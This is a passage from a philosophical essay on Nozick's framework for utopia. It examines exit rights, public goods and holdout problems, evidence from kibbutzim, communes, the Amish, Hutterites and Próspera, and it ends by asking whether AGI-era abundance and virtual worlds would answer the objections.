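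But people can rule out leaving even when the law allows it. The twenty monks may leave their gate unlocked and never think of walking through it. Some might say that their vow is worth keeping only because they could break it. The framework doesn't stop anyone from living like this, and Nozick's theory of rights might permit more enforcement of vows than most monks would want.

Enforcement matters more when one person gives up a great deal because of another's promise. A man who abandons his trade at thirty to join his wife's remote community needs some assurance that she won't leave him there at sixty. A contract for compensation would partly protect him. But it would put a price on leaving, and the couple may have wanted a marriage in which neither ever thought about that price.

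Contracts can do even less for duties that people believe they never chose. The herders think that their ancestors entrusted the valley to them. A young herder who compares the valley with three cities and signs up for another ten years may do the same work as his grandfather, but he does it because he prefers it, whereas his grandfather thought he had no right to do anything else. The framework lets the young man share his grandfather's belief, but that belief is harder to hold when his cousins have left and everyone knows that he could too. Nozick suggests that people can revive rejected patterns from records, but this wouldn't help much. Later generations could follow the herders' old routes, but they would have chosen herding from among other ways of life rather than inherited it as a duty.

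Nozick could answer that the alternative is to hold people in the valley against their will, which most readers will agree is worse. This is a good justification for free exit, but it depends on the view that a person's wish to leave matters more than a duty he was born with, which the herders reject.

### Where free choosers come from

The philosopher Charles Taylor argues that people who value free choice have unchosen duties of their own. In his view, people should have a right to choose how to live because we value their capacity to think for themselves and direct their own lives. Valuing that capacity gives us reason to help it develop, in ourselves and in others, and not merely to leave people alone. He thinks most people can develop it only in a certain kind of society. Taylor concludes that anyone who claims the right also has an obligation to belong to such a society and support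 it, so Nozick can't begin with individual rights and leave this obligation to each person's choice.

The filter needs people with this capacity, since they have to compare communities and judge their own. Nozick gives a partial answer when he agrees with Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of early American democracy, that people acquire the virtues and judgement suited to freedom only by being free. This is partly true, because people often learn to choose well by first choosing badly. But it doesn't explain how a child gets the education she needs before she can start choosing. Tocqueville himself thought Americans learned to govern themselves partly through jury service, which was a legal duty.

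Taylor's argument is weaker as a case against leaving. A woman who grows up in a free city and moves to a farming commune hasn't made anyone less able to choose, and she may keep paying for the schools and courts that made her free. She fails to meet the obligation Taylor describes only if moving lets her stop contributing. His argument therefore gives a reason to make people help pay for these institutions wherever they live, but not to make them stay. A minimal state can't make people pay for schools.

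## Which shared goods can voluntary communities not supply?

Schools benefit people who don't pay for them, because everyone gains from neighbours who can read a contract or sit on a jury. Many other goods are like this, and a voluntary framework supplies some of them worse than others. A flood wall protects a town whether or not the town helped to build it. A quiet holy day exists only if nearly everyone on the streets observes it. And if a country owes an apology for a past crime, no group of its citizens, however large, can make that apology for it.

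Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls a good public if nobody controls how it is distributed, except that each person decides how much use to make of it. Some goods are public only because of the available technology, such as a town's water supply before somebody installs meters. But nobody could meter the benefits of living in a tolerant or educated society, and Raz calls such goods collective goods.

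Charles Taylor makes a different distinction in his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods". The flood wall protects everyone at once, but each person gets a dry house of his own from it. *Charles Taylor's Langue/Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's Networks of Giving and Receiving* explains that Taylor thinks some goods, by contrast, can't be fully described by referring to particular individuals. A language is one example, because a person can say something witty in French only if the French language exists. Friendship is another, because two people who secretly like each other aren't yet friends. Teaching notes by Rothfork summarise Taylor's complaint that utilitarians treat all value as something individuals possess but quietly rely on a shared culture to explain why people find things valuable.

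Taylor's argument doesn't by itself show that voluntary communities can't supply these goods. Friendship needs only two people, and twenty monks can sustain a liturgy. The framework has a problem only when a good needs more people than would freely join.

### The flood wall

Suppose ten towns lie along a river. A wall would cost 800 and be worth 150 to each town. If one town refuses to pay, the other nine can build the wall for about 89 each and still come out ahead. Even six towns could do it, at about 133 each, but five couldn't, because each would have to pay 160. So the towns can still build the wall if as many as four refuse to pay, but every town might wait in the hope of being one of those four.

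Nozick wouldn't let people who build a shared good demand payment from others who benefit from it. In Part I he attacks the principle that people who benefit from others' joint efforts must do their share. He imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns spending a day entertaining everyone with it. He denies that enjoying the broadcasts obliges you to give up a day when your turn comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he never says whether public goods require forced payments. Mack, who wrote the entry, even thinks it is a mistake to believe that Nozick's minimal state taxes people, although other accounts assume that it does. If Mack is right, even the army depends on voluntary payments.

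Nozick explains why the builders needn't collect everything the wall is worth. If people had to hand over the full value of every benefit they received, you would also owe your neighbours for the benefit of having neighbours who pay you, and the debts would never end. Builders need only recover somewhat more than their costs for a useful thing to get built. A community that owns the whole flood plain can do this by including a contribution in the rent. So the framework has trouble with ordinary public goods mainly when their benefits cross from one community to another, and even then a few refusals to contribute don't stop the good from being supplied.

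### The holy day

A few refusals can ruin a holy day. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, and 990 of them would each value a traffic-free holy day at 100 a year. The other ten drive for a living and would each lose 500. Closing the streets would be worth 99,000 to the majority and cost the drivers 5,000. If each of the 990 paid 6, each driver would receive 594, and every resident would be 94 better off.

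But if any driver may refuse, each has a reason to settle last. Suppose nine have agreed to accept 594 each, for a total of 5,346. The tenth knows that the holy day is worth 99,000 to the others and that they can't have it without his agreement, so he can demand up to the remaining 93,654. The other nine drivers know this too. If all ten demand 20,000, the total comes to 200,000 and the streets stay open, though everyone could have gained from closing them.

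The drivers have less power if one car does less damage. If a day with a single car on the streets were still worth 80 to each of the 990, removing that car would be worth only 19,800 to them in total, which is still about forty times what the last driver would lose.

The outcome also depends on which rights people start with. If each resident had a right to quiet streets, the ten drivers would need permission from all 990 others, who would together want at least 99,000. The drivers would offer at most 5,000, so the streets would stay quiet. The economist Ronald Coase argued that when bargaining takes no time, effort or money, people will reach the efficient arrangement whoever starts with the right. Bargaining among this many people would take considerable effort, so the initial right probably decides the outcome.

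A right to quiet could fail in the same way. If the drivers stood to lose 50,000 each, keeping the streets open would be better for the town as a whole, but any one of the 990 could refuse to consent unless given most of the drivers' gains. A framework has to include one rule or the other. A rule that lets people drive unless they agree not to makes life easier for those who can each obtain their good individually.

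Nozick writes that a large and popular movement in a free society should be able to achieve its ends without forcing anyone. This is plausible for a movement that wants more people to keep the holy day at home, because it succeeds a little more with each convert. But a movement that wants quiet streets can win over 99 per cent of the town and still fail, because the remaining 1 per cent can keep making noise. A sect that jointly owned the streets could close them, but residents without that ownership would have to buy out the holdouts.

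Languages decline more gradually. Suppose 95 per cent of the people in a region speak the local language, everyone speaks a larger one, and people switch to the larger language whenever someone present would be left out. If people mix at random, about a third of gatherings of eight will include someone who doesn't speak the local language. Parents may see this and send their children to school in the larger language, even if they would all prefer the local one to survive. Quebec's Charter of the French Language, passed in 1977, requires most children to attend school in French, which a minimal state couldn't do. Taylor has defended Quebec's aim, pointing out that such laws try to ensure that there will be French speakers in the future, as well as serving people who already speak French.

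### Contracts that depend on other people

Nozick discusses a related problem in chapter 8 of his book, *Equality, Envy, Exploitation, Etc*. He imagines a state that makes each rich person send a monthly money order to a poor stranger's post office box, a scheme that everyone who pays supports. He asks why any of them should stop paying if the state no longer forced them to, since each payment would still help the same stranger.

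Nozick considers several answers. Some people want poverty abolished, which a single gift won't do. He replies that reducing the cases of an evil from two to one matters as much as reducing them from one to none, and that only an ideologue would deny it. He takes more seriously the possibility that poor people's troubles make one another worse, so a gift to one person does less good unless others get help at the same time. Donors may also feel like "suckers" if their equally rich neighbours give nothing, or worry about falling behind them. He proposes a conditional contract, like the landowners' covenant, that binds each donor only if the others give too.

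Such a contract might raise the 5,940 for the holy day, but not as easily as Nozick's example suggests. He thinks few donors would want to leave the giving to others, because each gift helps a particular person. In the town, if one resident keeps her 6, the fund still has 5,934, more than enough to cover the drivers' losses. If the contract required all 990 signatures, one stubborn or indifferent resident could block it. If it required only 900, at 6.60 each, ninety people could enjoy the holy day without paying, and everyone would like to be among them. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed an improvement in which the organiser promises a small bonus to everyone who signs if too few others do, so that people have less reason to wait.

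No contract among the 990 can make the ten drivers sell, which is the harder problem. Nozick considers people who would refuse to give to the poor whatever anyone else did. "They don't desire to be free riders," he writes; "they don't care about the ride at all." He says that forcing them to contribute wouldn't make everyone better off and would violate their rights. He thinks the other donors should learn to ignore the people who refuse, if there are only a few.

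This is good advice for donors, whose gifts still help the poor even if a few rich people give nothing. The 990 can't follow it, because they want the refusers' cars off the streets. Forcing the drivers to stop wouldn't leave them worse off if they were compensated. With 594 in compensation, each would gain 94 by his own estimate. The drivers' right to refuse is now the only obstacle to closing the streets.

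Nozick had already let the state override a similar refusal, since it may stop people from enforcing their own rights if it compensates them. If compensation is enough to justify that, one can ask why it doesn't also justify making people pay for public goods, or closing the streets. Mack recalls asking Nozick around 1980 whether he had foreseen that his treatment of rights might support an argument for taxing people to supply public goods. Nozick said he hadn't.

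One of Nozick's reasons for not allowing forced exchanges in general is that someone who takes a thing and pays only for the owner's loss keeps the whole gain from the exchange. The town could meet this objection by paying 594 instead of 500, but it would have more trouble finding out that 500 is the right figure. Once drivers know that the town will pay for their losses, each has a reason to claim 5,000. Suppose also that one driver would lose far more than the rest because she spends the holy day driving to see her dying mother. She could show this by refusing if her consent were required, but if an official sets the price, she may have to give up the visit for 594.

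### Speaking in everyone's name

Even if all ten drivers agreed to sell, some people would still want something that can't be bought, such as the "doubly total" relationship, which would unite everyone in love and a common task. Nozick discusses this relationship under the heading "Total Communities", where he grants that the framework doesn't provide or guarantee "any common goal that all pursue jointly".

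The framework cannot guarantee love, but this is a minor loss because no state could produce love by force. A government can, however, perform official acts even if some citizens object. Suppose a country of a million people once drove a smaller people off their land. Under the framework, 950,000 citizens could sign an apology and pay for a memorial. The victims' descendants might welcome the apology, but it would come from 950,000 individuals, and the descendants may have been waiting for one from the country.

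Nozick later thought he had overlooked something of this kind. In "The Zigzag of Politics", a chapter of *The Examined Life* (1989), he called his earlier libertarian position "seriously inadequate". It had considered only what government is for and neglected what government action means. He thought people want to mark some concerns as important by addressing them together and officially, and that doing so also strengthens their private efforts. Private donations might relieve poverty just as well, but they wouldn't officially express the whole society's concern for the poor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as using government to express human solidarity.

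Nozick accepted that some people would have to pay for programmes they didn't care about, because otherwise the society wouldn't be speaking for everyone. But he suggested that people with moral objections to a particular programme might pay for something else instead, plus 5 per cent, so someone whose share was 40 would pay 42. The surcharge would discourage people from inventing objections, but sincere objectors would have to pay it too.

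Nozick changed his mind less than this suggests. In *An Interview with Robert Nozick*, Sanchez (2001) asked him whether he would call himself a libertarian again. Nozick replied that he had never stopped and had only become less "hardcore", and that the rumours of his deviation were "much exaggerated". He pointed to his last book, *Invariances* (2001), which describes several levels of ethics. The most basic level requires people to respect one another and cooperate voluntarily, while the higher ones call for helping and caring for others. Nozick thought a society should enforce only the basic level. In *A Postscript on Nozick*, Sanchez (2011) cited this passage against the journalist Matt Yglesias, who had argued that Nozick gave up his deeper objection to redistributive taxation even if he remained a libertarian on other grounds, and Yglesias backed off.

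The two positions seem incompatible. If solidarity belongs to the higher levels, then by 2001 Nozick thought that no society should force people to pay for expressing it, whereas in 1989 he thought that a society sometimes could. He may still have believed that joint political action has the value he described, since that belief is compatible with thinking it wrong to make objectors take part.

The 1989 argument also leaves room for doubt about what a government expresses by doing nothing. A state that funds no churches isn't declaring that God doesn't exist, and if everyone understood that the state dealt only with rights, its silence about poverty needn't express indifference. But this reply doesn't cover every official act. If the country's own army drove the smaller people off their land, the state violated their rights, and even a minimal state could apologise to them as part of the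 redress.

### Does anyone have a right to other people's participation?

Nozick's general answer is that people have no right to make others take part in what they value. Being greatly affected by a decision doesn't give anyone a right to vote on it, as with Toscanini's orchestra. If four men propose to the same woman, the choice is still hers. He would say the ten drivers likewise have no duty to give the town a quiet day.

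The comparison is unfair to the 990, who want much less from the drivers than a husband wants from a wife. The drivers would only have to leave their cars at home one day a year, and they would be paid for it. They wouldn't have to pray or pretend to believe anything. Being made to join in a national apology may cost a taxpayer only a few pence, but in one way it is more of a burden than a day without driving, because it has him saying, through his government, something he may think is false.

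Raz agrees with part of Nozick's answer. He thinks that one person's interest in a collective good is rarely enough to give that person a right to it, because supplying the good would restrict nearly everyone else. But Raz denies that political morality consists only of individual rights. A government may have a duty to supply a collective good because it matters to a great many people, even though none of them could demand it alone. Nozick's answer is decisive only if people already believe that nothing except the protection of rights can justify force, which Part III was not supposed to assume.

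However, the number of people who want something can't be enough to justify imposing it. Suppose the ten want to open a mosque, each of the 990 would pay 100 to keep it out of the town, and stopping it would cost each of the ten 500. The sums are the same as before, but few people would let the town ban the mosque and send each worshipper a cheque for 594. Nozick's rule protects the worshippers without anyone having to judge their neighbours' motives. A state that closed the streets but left the mosque alone would need a reason to treat the two differently.

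It could say that the street closure applies to everyone, while the ban would single out one religion. But even a general closure has to fall on some day. Suppose 400 of the 990 want Friday, 350 want Saturday and 240 want Sunday. They might all prefer a compulsory holy day to none and still not agree on which day. Nozick makes the same point about taxes in a footnote, observing that everyone may favour some compulsory scheme without agreeing on any particular one.

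In *Braunfeld v. Brown* (1961), Orthodox Jewish shopkeepers in Philadelphia challenged a Pennsylvania law that made them close on Sundays. Their religion already kept them from working on Saturdays, so they lost two days of trade a week while their Christian competitors lost one, and one of them said he would have to give up his business. The US Supreme Court upheld the law because it considered a common day of rest a legitimate state purpose. Under Nozick's framework, the shopkeepers could have opened on Sundays, and anyone who wanted a quiet Sunday in Philadelphia would have had to pay them to close.

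## Which ways of life have survived where members could leave?

The Philadelphia shopkeepers kept their Sabbath even though they lost a day's trade every week. A way of life can evidently survive some disadvantage, and much of the dispute about Nozick's framework depends on how much. Nozick expects communities to improve as people leave the bad ones. Singer and Wolff expect egalitarian communities to lose their most productive members, while Iannaccone's theory implies that very strict groups may do well. We can check these predictions against several kinds of real community, though none has existed under anything like the framework.

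### Counting the volunteers

In 1978, after spending a year in Jerusalem, Nozick himself looked at the kibbutz to learn what share of people would choose to live under socialism. He couldn't learn this from communist countries, which gave people no choice, or from elections in countries like Sweden, where people may vote for socialists because they expect to gain from it. The magazine *Reason* published his essay as *Who Would Chose [sic] Socialism?*

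By then the kibbutzim were prosperous and widely admired, with good schools, many kinds of work and some tax benefits, so Nozick inferred that most Israelis who lived elsewhere didn't want that life. Kibbutz residents made up 3.5 per cent of Israel's Jews and about 6 per cent of its Ashkenazim, who are Jews of mainly central and eastern European descent. Nozick thought the Ashkenazim more receptive to socialism than any other population. He allowed that some people stayed out because their spouses objected, and that others stayed in because they had no portable pension. To be generous, he raised the figure to 9 per cent. He concluded that voluntary socialism would never attract enough people to transform a society, and that this is why socialists might be tempted to use force.

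Nozick reports that 85 per cent of kibbutz residents were Ashkenazi. His figures also imply, though he doesn't mention it, that only about 1 per cent of other Jewish Israelis lived on a kibbutz. Kibbutzim chose their members, and a reviewer complains in The Forward's *Why The Idea Of An Egalitarian Kibbutz Was Always A Myth* that they excluded unskilled and non-Ashkenazi Jews. Nozick would presumably attribute the difference between the groups to ideology, but if the reviewer is right, it partly reflects whom the kibbutzim would accept.

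Someone who wanted the equal incomes of a kibbutz usually also had to accept a small village and a communal dining hall, and for decades many kibbutzim had children sleep apart from their parents. Nozick counts a person who liked the equality but not the rest as having rejected socialism. He also counts someone who wants free medical care for the whole country but doesn't want to live in a commune, although he says he is measuring only the desire for socialist relations between people.

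Even so, the essay weakens the socialist excuse that these communities failed to attract most Israelis because they lacked land, capital or respect. But existential utopians want only that their kind of community be available, and by that standard a country where one Jew in thirty lives on a kibbutz is a success.

### Which kibbutzim stayed equal

A financial crisis soon provided a better test than a head count. Kibbutzim had borrowed heavily during years of high inflation, and when the government brought inflation down in 1985, their debts became very expensive. Some owed far more than others. In *The Limits of Equality*, the economist Ran Abramitzky (2008) assembled new data to compare kibbutzim that stayed rich through the crisis with those that became poor.

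He found that productive members were the most likely to leave, and that fewer people left the wealthier kibbutzim, which also stayed more equal. Members who leave give up their claim on the common property, so the more a kibbutz owns, the more they lose by leaving. In the imaginary commune of ten, the high producers would have stayed if they had valued membership enough, and common property makes membership worth more. An engineer whose kibbutz loses its wealth to debts may therefore do better by leaving, even if her pay and her opinion of equality stay the same.

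Kibbutzim that borrowed recklessly may also have been worse managed or less united, so the comparison isn't a true experiment. But in a companion paper, Abramitzky also followed individuals between the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995. People who left kibbutzim later earned more than comparable migrants, and people who moved in had earned less than others before they came. This matches Singer's prediction that the able would leave and the less able would apply.

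Nearly all kibbutzim shared equally before the crisis, but by about 2010 roughly three-quarters paid members different amounts. The oldest kibbutz had changed earlier. Sanchez (2007), in *Kibbutz Kibitz*, cites a Guardian report that its 320 members, whose salaries had gone into a common account, would now earn according to ability and keep what they earned. Sanchez thought the change supported Nozick's essay.

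Kibbutzim shared equally for most of the twentieth century. Equal sharing lasted longest in the rich ones, and Abramitzky found that ideology also helped sustain it. When kibbutzim gave it up, their members usually voted for the change and stayed in the same villages, so the communities survived by changing the feature they were founded for. Nozick could count this as his filter working, since he expects people to modify communities as well as leave them, but members who still believed in equal shares had less reason to welcome the change.

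It is also hard to say how much of the earlier success was voluntary. Wealth kept members in by making it costly to leave, and much of that wealth came from outside. Besides the tax benefits, kibbutzim had cheap credit and farmed land leased from public bodies, and after the crisis the government and the banks wrote off much of their debt. We can't tell from the kibbutzim alone how long equal sharing would last without such help.

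### Religious and secular communes

Nineteenth-century Americans founded hundreds of communes, usually with much less help. The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 of them in a 2000 study. Twenty years after their founding, 39 per cent of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones. If the risk of failure was the same every year, about 5 per cent of the surviving religious communes and 13 per cent of the surviving secular ones failed each year.

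To find out why, Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records of the rituals and restrictions that 83 communes imposed on their members, such as celibacy or bans on alcohol or meat. They were testing a theory, similar to Iannaccone's, that requiring sacrifices helps members trust one another with shared work. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but secular communes that demanded more did not.

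The theory predicts that demanding sacrifice should screen out the uncommitted whatever they believe, but sacrifice seems to have helped communes last only where members thought God required it. This suggests that making a secular commune unpleasant to join is unlikely to save it. Longevity may also explain part of the connection between sacrifice and survival, because a commune that lasts fifty years has time to adopt more rules than one that lasts two, and it leaves historians more records of them.

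One village in Indiana housed a religious commune and then a secular one. The Harmony Society, a celibate German community, built the village in 1814 and sold it to the Welsh industrialist and socialist Robert Owen in 1825. Owen's commune had the same fields and buildings but broke up in about two years, while the Harmonists moved to Pennsylvania and kept going until 1905. Religion isn't the only difference between the two groups, though. The Harmonists had emigrated together and spoke German in an English-speaking country, while Owen invited almost anyone to come, so his commune brought together strangers who could easily go home if they quarrelled.

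More recently, the sociologists Christopher Bader, Carson Mencken and James Parker checked which of 454 American communes, taken from a list kept by the Fellowship for Intentional Community, survived from 1995 to 2000. Religion made no significant direct difference once they took account of other factors. Survival depended instead on how many people lived in the commune, how long it had existed and whether it owned its land.

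Differences in method could explain why the two sets of results differ. Sosis counted from each commune's founding, whereas many of the communes on the modern list had already survived the early years, when most fail. And if religion helps a commune to grow or to buy land, a study that holds size and ownership constant will miss that part of its influence. But religion may also have become less important to communes than it was in Owen's day.

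The finding about land has two possible explanations. A commune that rents can lose its home if the landlord changes his mind, so communes with enough capital to buy would have an advantage unrelated to how good they are to live in. Alternatively, the most committed groups may be the ones that go to the trouble of buying. Only the first explanation would support the objection that initial holdings decide which ways of life survive, and the study doesn't separate the two.

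### Growing from within

The Amish have done better than almost any commune. According to the *Amish Population Profile 2026*, from Elizabethtown College's Young Center, 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, up from about 318,390 in 2017. In the latest year they founded 43 settlements, and no existing settlement dissolved. The Young Center estimates that the population doubles about every 20 years, although at the latest year's growth rate of 2.5 per cent, doubling would take 28 years.

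Hardly any of this growth comes from outsiders. Amish couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as young adults. Suppose every child grows up and marries, and nobody converts. The next generation then depends on two numbers:

| Children per couple | Share who stay | Adult members who replace each couple |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 4.25 |
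| 5 | 40% | 2 |
| 2 | 100% | 2 |
| 2 | 85% | 1.7 |

More than half of Amish children could therefore leave without the population shrinking. A community that also kept 85 per cent of its children, but had only two per couple, would shrink to less than half its size in five generations. The framework's filter would eliminate this community while the Amish multiplied, even though both kept the same share of the children they raised.

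The Shakers, a celibate Protestant sect with thousands of members in the nineteenth century, could replace members only by converting people or taking in other people's children. Today they have one village, in Maine, with a handful of members. Nozick expects communities to survive by being attractive, and the Shakers, who persuaded thousands of adults to join, were arguably more attractive than the Amish.

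Amish retention is still impressive, because young people decide as adults whether to accept baptism, and those who leave before then don't break a vow. But their choice is hard to interpret, because many left school at about 14, as *Yoder* permits, and their families and future customers are mostly Amish. The 85 per cent who stay probably do so partly because the life is very good and partly because other lives are very hard to enter.

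The Hutterites are a better comparison with the kibbutzim than the Amish are on whether people will go on sharing property. Hutterites own everything in common, while Amish families own their farms and businesses privately. The Hutterite population grew from 443 in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, or more than 4 per cent a year. Almost all of that growth came from births, as families then commonly had ten children. Hutterite families are now much smaller, but recent estimates put the population at roughly 50,000.

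Both kibbutzim and Hutterite colonies pool their income, and people who leave either have traditionally taken little with them. Young kibbutz members could still leave and start a career, because they spoke the same language as other Israelis, served in the army with them and had a good education. Young Hutterites have a harder time starting over, because they grow up speaking a German dialect, with less schooling and few outside friends. The kibbutz came closer to teaching children about the range of alternatives, as Nozick said they should be taught, and it kept equal sharing for a shorter time than the colonies have.

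### Próspera and the Honduran state

All these communities are old or grew out of old traditions. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, is new and much closer to Nozick's politics. In 2013 Honduras passed a law allowing zones, known as ZEDEs, with their own rules, taxes and courts. According to the company's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), filed in international arbitration against Honduras, the law guaranteed investors 50 years of legal stability, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2014. The company obtained its zone in 2017. Próspera started with about $120 million, much of it from Silicon Valley investors, according to la diaria's *Próspera*.

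In late 2021 Hondurans elected Xiomara Castro, who had promised to abolish the zones, and Congress repealed the law in 2022. In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional, as Reuters reported in *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024). The judges were unanimous on that, but according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*, they split eight to seven on whether to annul the zones retroactively. The company calls the court stacked and the decision deeply flawed.

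Castro's government also withdrew from the convention behind the World Bank's arbitration centre, where Próspera had brought its claim. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that her successor, Nasry Asfura, signed the convention again on 6 March 2026. The company once sought as much as 10.7 billion dollars, according to Simson's *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras* (2026). It now asks for either its legal rights back or 1.63 billion dollars. In *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the arbitrators refused to hear Honduras's objections to their jurisdiction separately, so the case is going ahead in full.

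The change of president hasn't ended the conflict within Honduras. In September 2026 the state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint for treason and usurpation against two people linked to the zone. The next day the company proposed talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). The attorney general has since said he is open to a settlement but must enforce the court's ruling.

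La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* reports that firms in Próspera still operate, but without the legal regime that drew them there. Próspera's chief executive, Erick Brimen, says it peaked at about 600 firms and 3,500 jobs, and that the regime's repeal kept many others away. On its website, the company claims more than 1,700 residents from 40 countries, though some may be registered there while living elsewhere.

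Libertarianism does badly on these figures if we apply Nozick's kibbutz test. Even if all 1,700 residents were Hondurans living on the island, they would be fewer than 2 in every 10,000 Hondurans. Nozick could fairly reply that Próspera is young, that most Hondurans couldn't afford to move there and that the government turned against it within a few years. But socialists can say similar things about most communes. The kibbutz is a better test than Próspera because it had several decades and a friendly state.

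Próspera also shows that a new community may want much that ownership doesn't provide. The constitutional lawyer Juan Carlos Barrientos told La Prensa that Honduras hasn't expropriated anyone, and that firms in the zone keep the same property rights as everybody else. But they lost the power to live under different laws. A minimal state would have few of the taxes and regulations that Próspera wanted to escape, so the company wouldn't have needed a special zone. In Honduras, though, one legislature tried to bind its successors for 50 years, and a later majority regarded this as giving away part of the country.

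### Exit, belief, births or subsidy?

Each of these explanations fits some communities better than others. Selection by exit fits the kibbutzim, where productive members left and most of the communities then gave up equal pay. It fits the Amish less well, since they grow quickly even though up to 15 per cent of their children leave. The evidence that belief helps communities survive is strongest for nineteenth-century communes and weak for modern ones. Birth rates explain most of the growth of the Amish and Hutterites, but not why the celibate Harmonists lasted about ninety years after settling in Indiana when Owen's followers lasted two.

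Outside subsidy matters most for the kibbutzim, while the Amish depend more on exemptions. According to EBSCO's *Amish Culture*, they are exempt from military drafts, from attending school until 16, and from paying into and collecting social security. By Nozick's standards these exemptions aren't favours, because a minimal state wouldn't run schools or pensions and the Amish would need far fewer exemptions.

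The long-lived communities, including wealthy kibbutzim, Hutterite colonies and Amish settlements, are all hard to leave, because members who go would lose property, family ties or a familiar way of life. This supports the suspicion that free exit works against ways of life that depend on commitment. But Owen's commune, which had little of this protection, would probably have failed anyway, because its members quarrelled about almost everything. The difficulty of leaving can keep a community together for a while, but it doesn't explain why people have ten children or why 85 per cent of them choose to be baptised.

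The Amish and Hutterites are about as far from libertarian individualism as any group in North America, yet they have multiplied in a society where adults may leave them. This supports Nozick on an important point, that voluntary association leaves room for people who aren't individualists. The evidence gives less support to his expectation that his filter will find better communities, because these communities survived partly for reasons, such as large families and limited schooling, that are little evidence of whether life in them is good.

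His critics' main proposal is also untested, because none of these communities began with a fair share of land or capital. Some kibbutzim farm land from which Palestinian Arabs fled or were driven in 1948, the Amish and Hutterites bought farms on land that settlers had taken from Native Americans, and Próspera began with money from some of the richest people in the world. We can't say how many poor groups would have founded lasting communities if they had been able to afford a site, because the data include only communities that got started.

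### Can any failure count against the framework?

All these communities have also lived under states that do far more than Nozick's would. In a note to Part III, he reasonably warns that an experiment may fail in a partly voluntary society and yet succeed in a wholly voluntary one. For example, from the 1940s to the early 1970s, the Canadian province of Alberta restricted the land that Hutterites could buy for new colonies. The Hutterites survived, but if a smaller group had died out under such a law, we could not have concluded that its way of life was unworkable.

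No wholly voluntary society exists, so if Nozick's defenders may blame every failure on the surrounding state, nothing that happens to a real community can count against his claims. Socialists could use the same excuse for every commune that collapses under capitalism. Nozick also doesn't discuss the reverse case, in which an experiment succeeds in a partly voluntary society but would fail in a wholly voluntary one. Kibbutzim, for example, might have given up equal pay much sooner without cheap credit and public land.

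In the *Reason* essay, published four years after the book, Nozick deals with this problem by choosing a case where conditions unusually favoured socialism. If few people chose it even then, he reasons, fewer still would choose it elsewhere. This is a good method, but it works only if conditions favoured socialism in every important respect. Israelis outside the kibbutz had a welfare state to support them if they fell ill or grew old, so they depended less on a commune for security. In a minimal state they would have no such guarantee, and more of them might want to join a group that promised to look after them. Nine per cent could therefore be too low an estimate for the society Nozick recommends.

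Despite his warning, people can test some claims by saying in advance which feature of the surroundings matters and then seeing what happens when it changes. Abramitzky did roughly this when he compared kibbutzim that the debt crisis had made poorer with those that stayed rich. Researchers could also ask whether Amish retention changed after 1972, when *Yoder* let children leave school earlier, or whether Hutterite colonies spread faster once Alberta lifted its restrictions. They can test particular claims about exit, wealth or schooling this way, but they can't learn how all these changes would work together in a minimal state, which would have no public schools, welfare or subsidised land.

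Nozick prefers trying many communities to designing the best one in advance. By the same reasoning, people should try several frameworks, including the socialist federation with market enclaves, before they settle on his. Yet nobody has tried his framework, and he wants its rules to stay fixed forever.

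## Would abundance and virtual worlds after AGI answer the objections?

Many of the objections to Nozick's framework arise from scarcity. The herders and the road builders want the same strip of river bank, and the southerners can't settle all their members because the northerners own nearly all the plots. Some writers hope that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could end much of this scarcity. Goods might become very cheap, and people might spend most of their lives in virtual worlds, computer-generated places in which they can act. Every group could then have its own territory without taking it from anyone.

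Abundance and virtual worlds would bring the real world much closer to Nozick's thought experiment. Virtual worlds could reduce each of the four differences he listed between the two. A community short of members could add artificial ones. People in worlds on separate computers wouldn't share a river or hear each other's traffic. Moving might take seconds, and an AI guide could tell people about thousands of alternatives, if their community allowed it. Virtual worlds would also help with the difference Nozick left out. In the real world, people who leave a community must take their land and goods from somewhere, but someone leaving a virtual valley could have a copy of it.

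### Three versions of the hope

In *Automation and Utopia*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2019) explicitly connects virtual worlds with Nozick. He argues that work is bad for most people and that we should hasten its automation. But he also thinks automation threatens human achievement, and one of his remedies is to retreat to virtual worlds. Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter (2023), in *Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life*, explain that he has two arguments for this. One is that people could live well by playing games. The other is that virtual worlds are a more practical way to realise Nozick's meta-utopia.

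Cea and colleagues complain that Danaher uses "virtual" too loosely. Danaher counts even games played without any technology as virtual, because he thinks much of ordinary life, such as religion and money, is already partly virtual. Cea and colleagues are right that his second argument needs computers, because a chess club in a park may give its members a purpose but doesn't give anyone new territory.

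The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy starts from a different problem, which is how to make a very capable AI pursue what people want when they want incompatible things. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy 2019) proposes giving each person a simulated universe that continually adjusts to his or her wishes, so that people's values don't have to be combined. You could be a king, a slave or a villain in yours. Two people could share a universe if they accepted a common set of values, but it would suit each of them less well, so Yampolskiy would give them a "divorce" option.

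*Deep Utopia* (2024), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, supposes that AI has gone well and that nobody needs human labour for any practical purpose. He mainly asks what would then give life meaning, not how rival communities could coexist. But he goes further than the other two by supposing that human nature is "fully malleable". Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* calls this a "plastic" utopia, in which people can change their desires as easily as their surroundings.

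### What gets easier

Abundance and virtual worlds would largely answer the objections about crowding. The 990 residents who want a quiet holy day could live in a copy of their town where nobody drives, and the ten drivers could keep the original. No driver could hold out for a fortune, since the others wouldn't need his consent. The Satmars could build as densely as they liked without disturbing anybody's garden. A village wouldn't need to buy five times its own area as a buffer.

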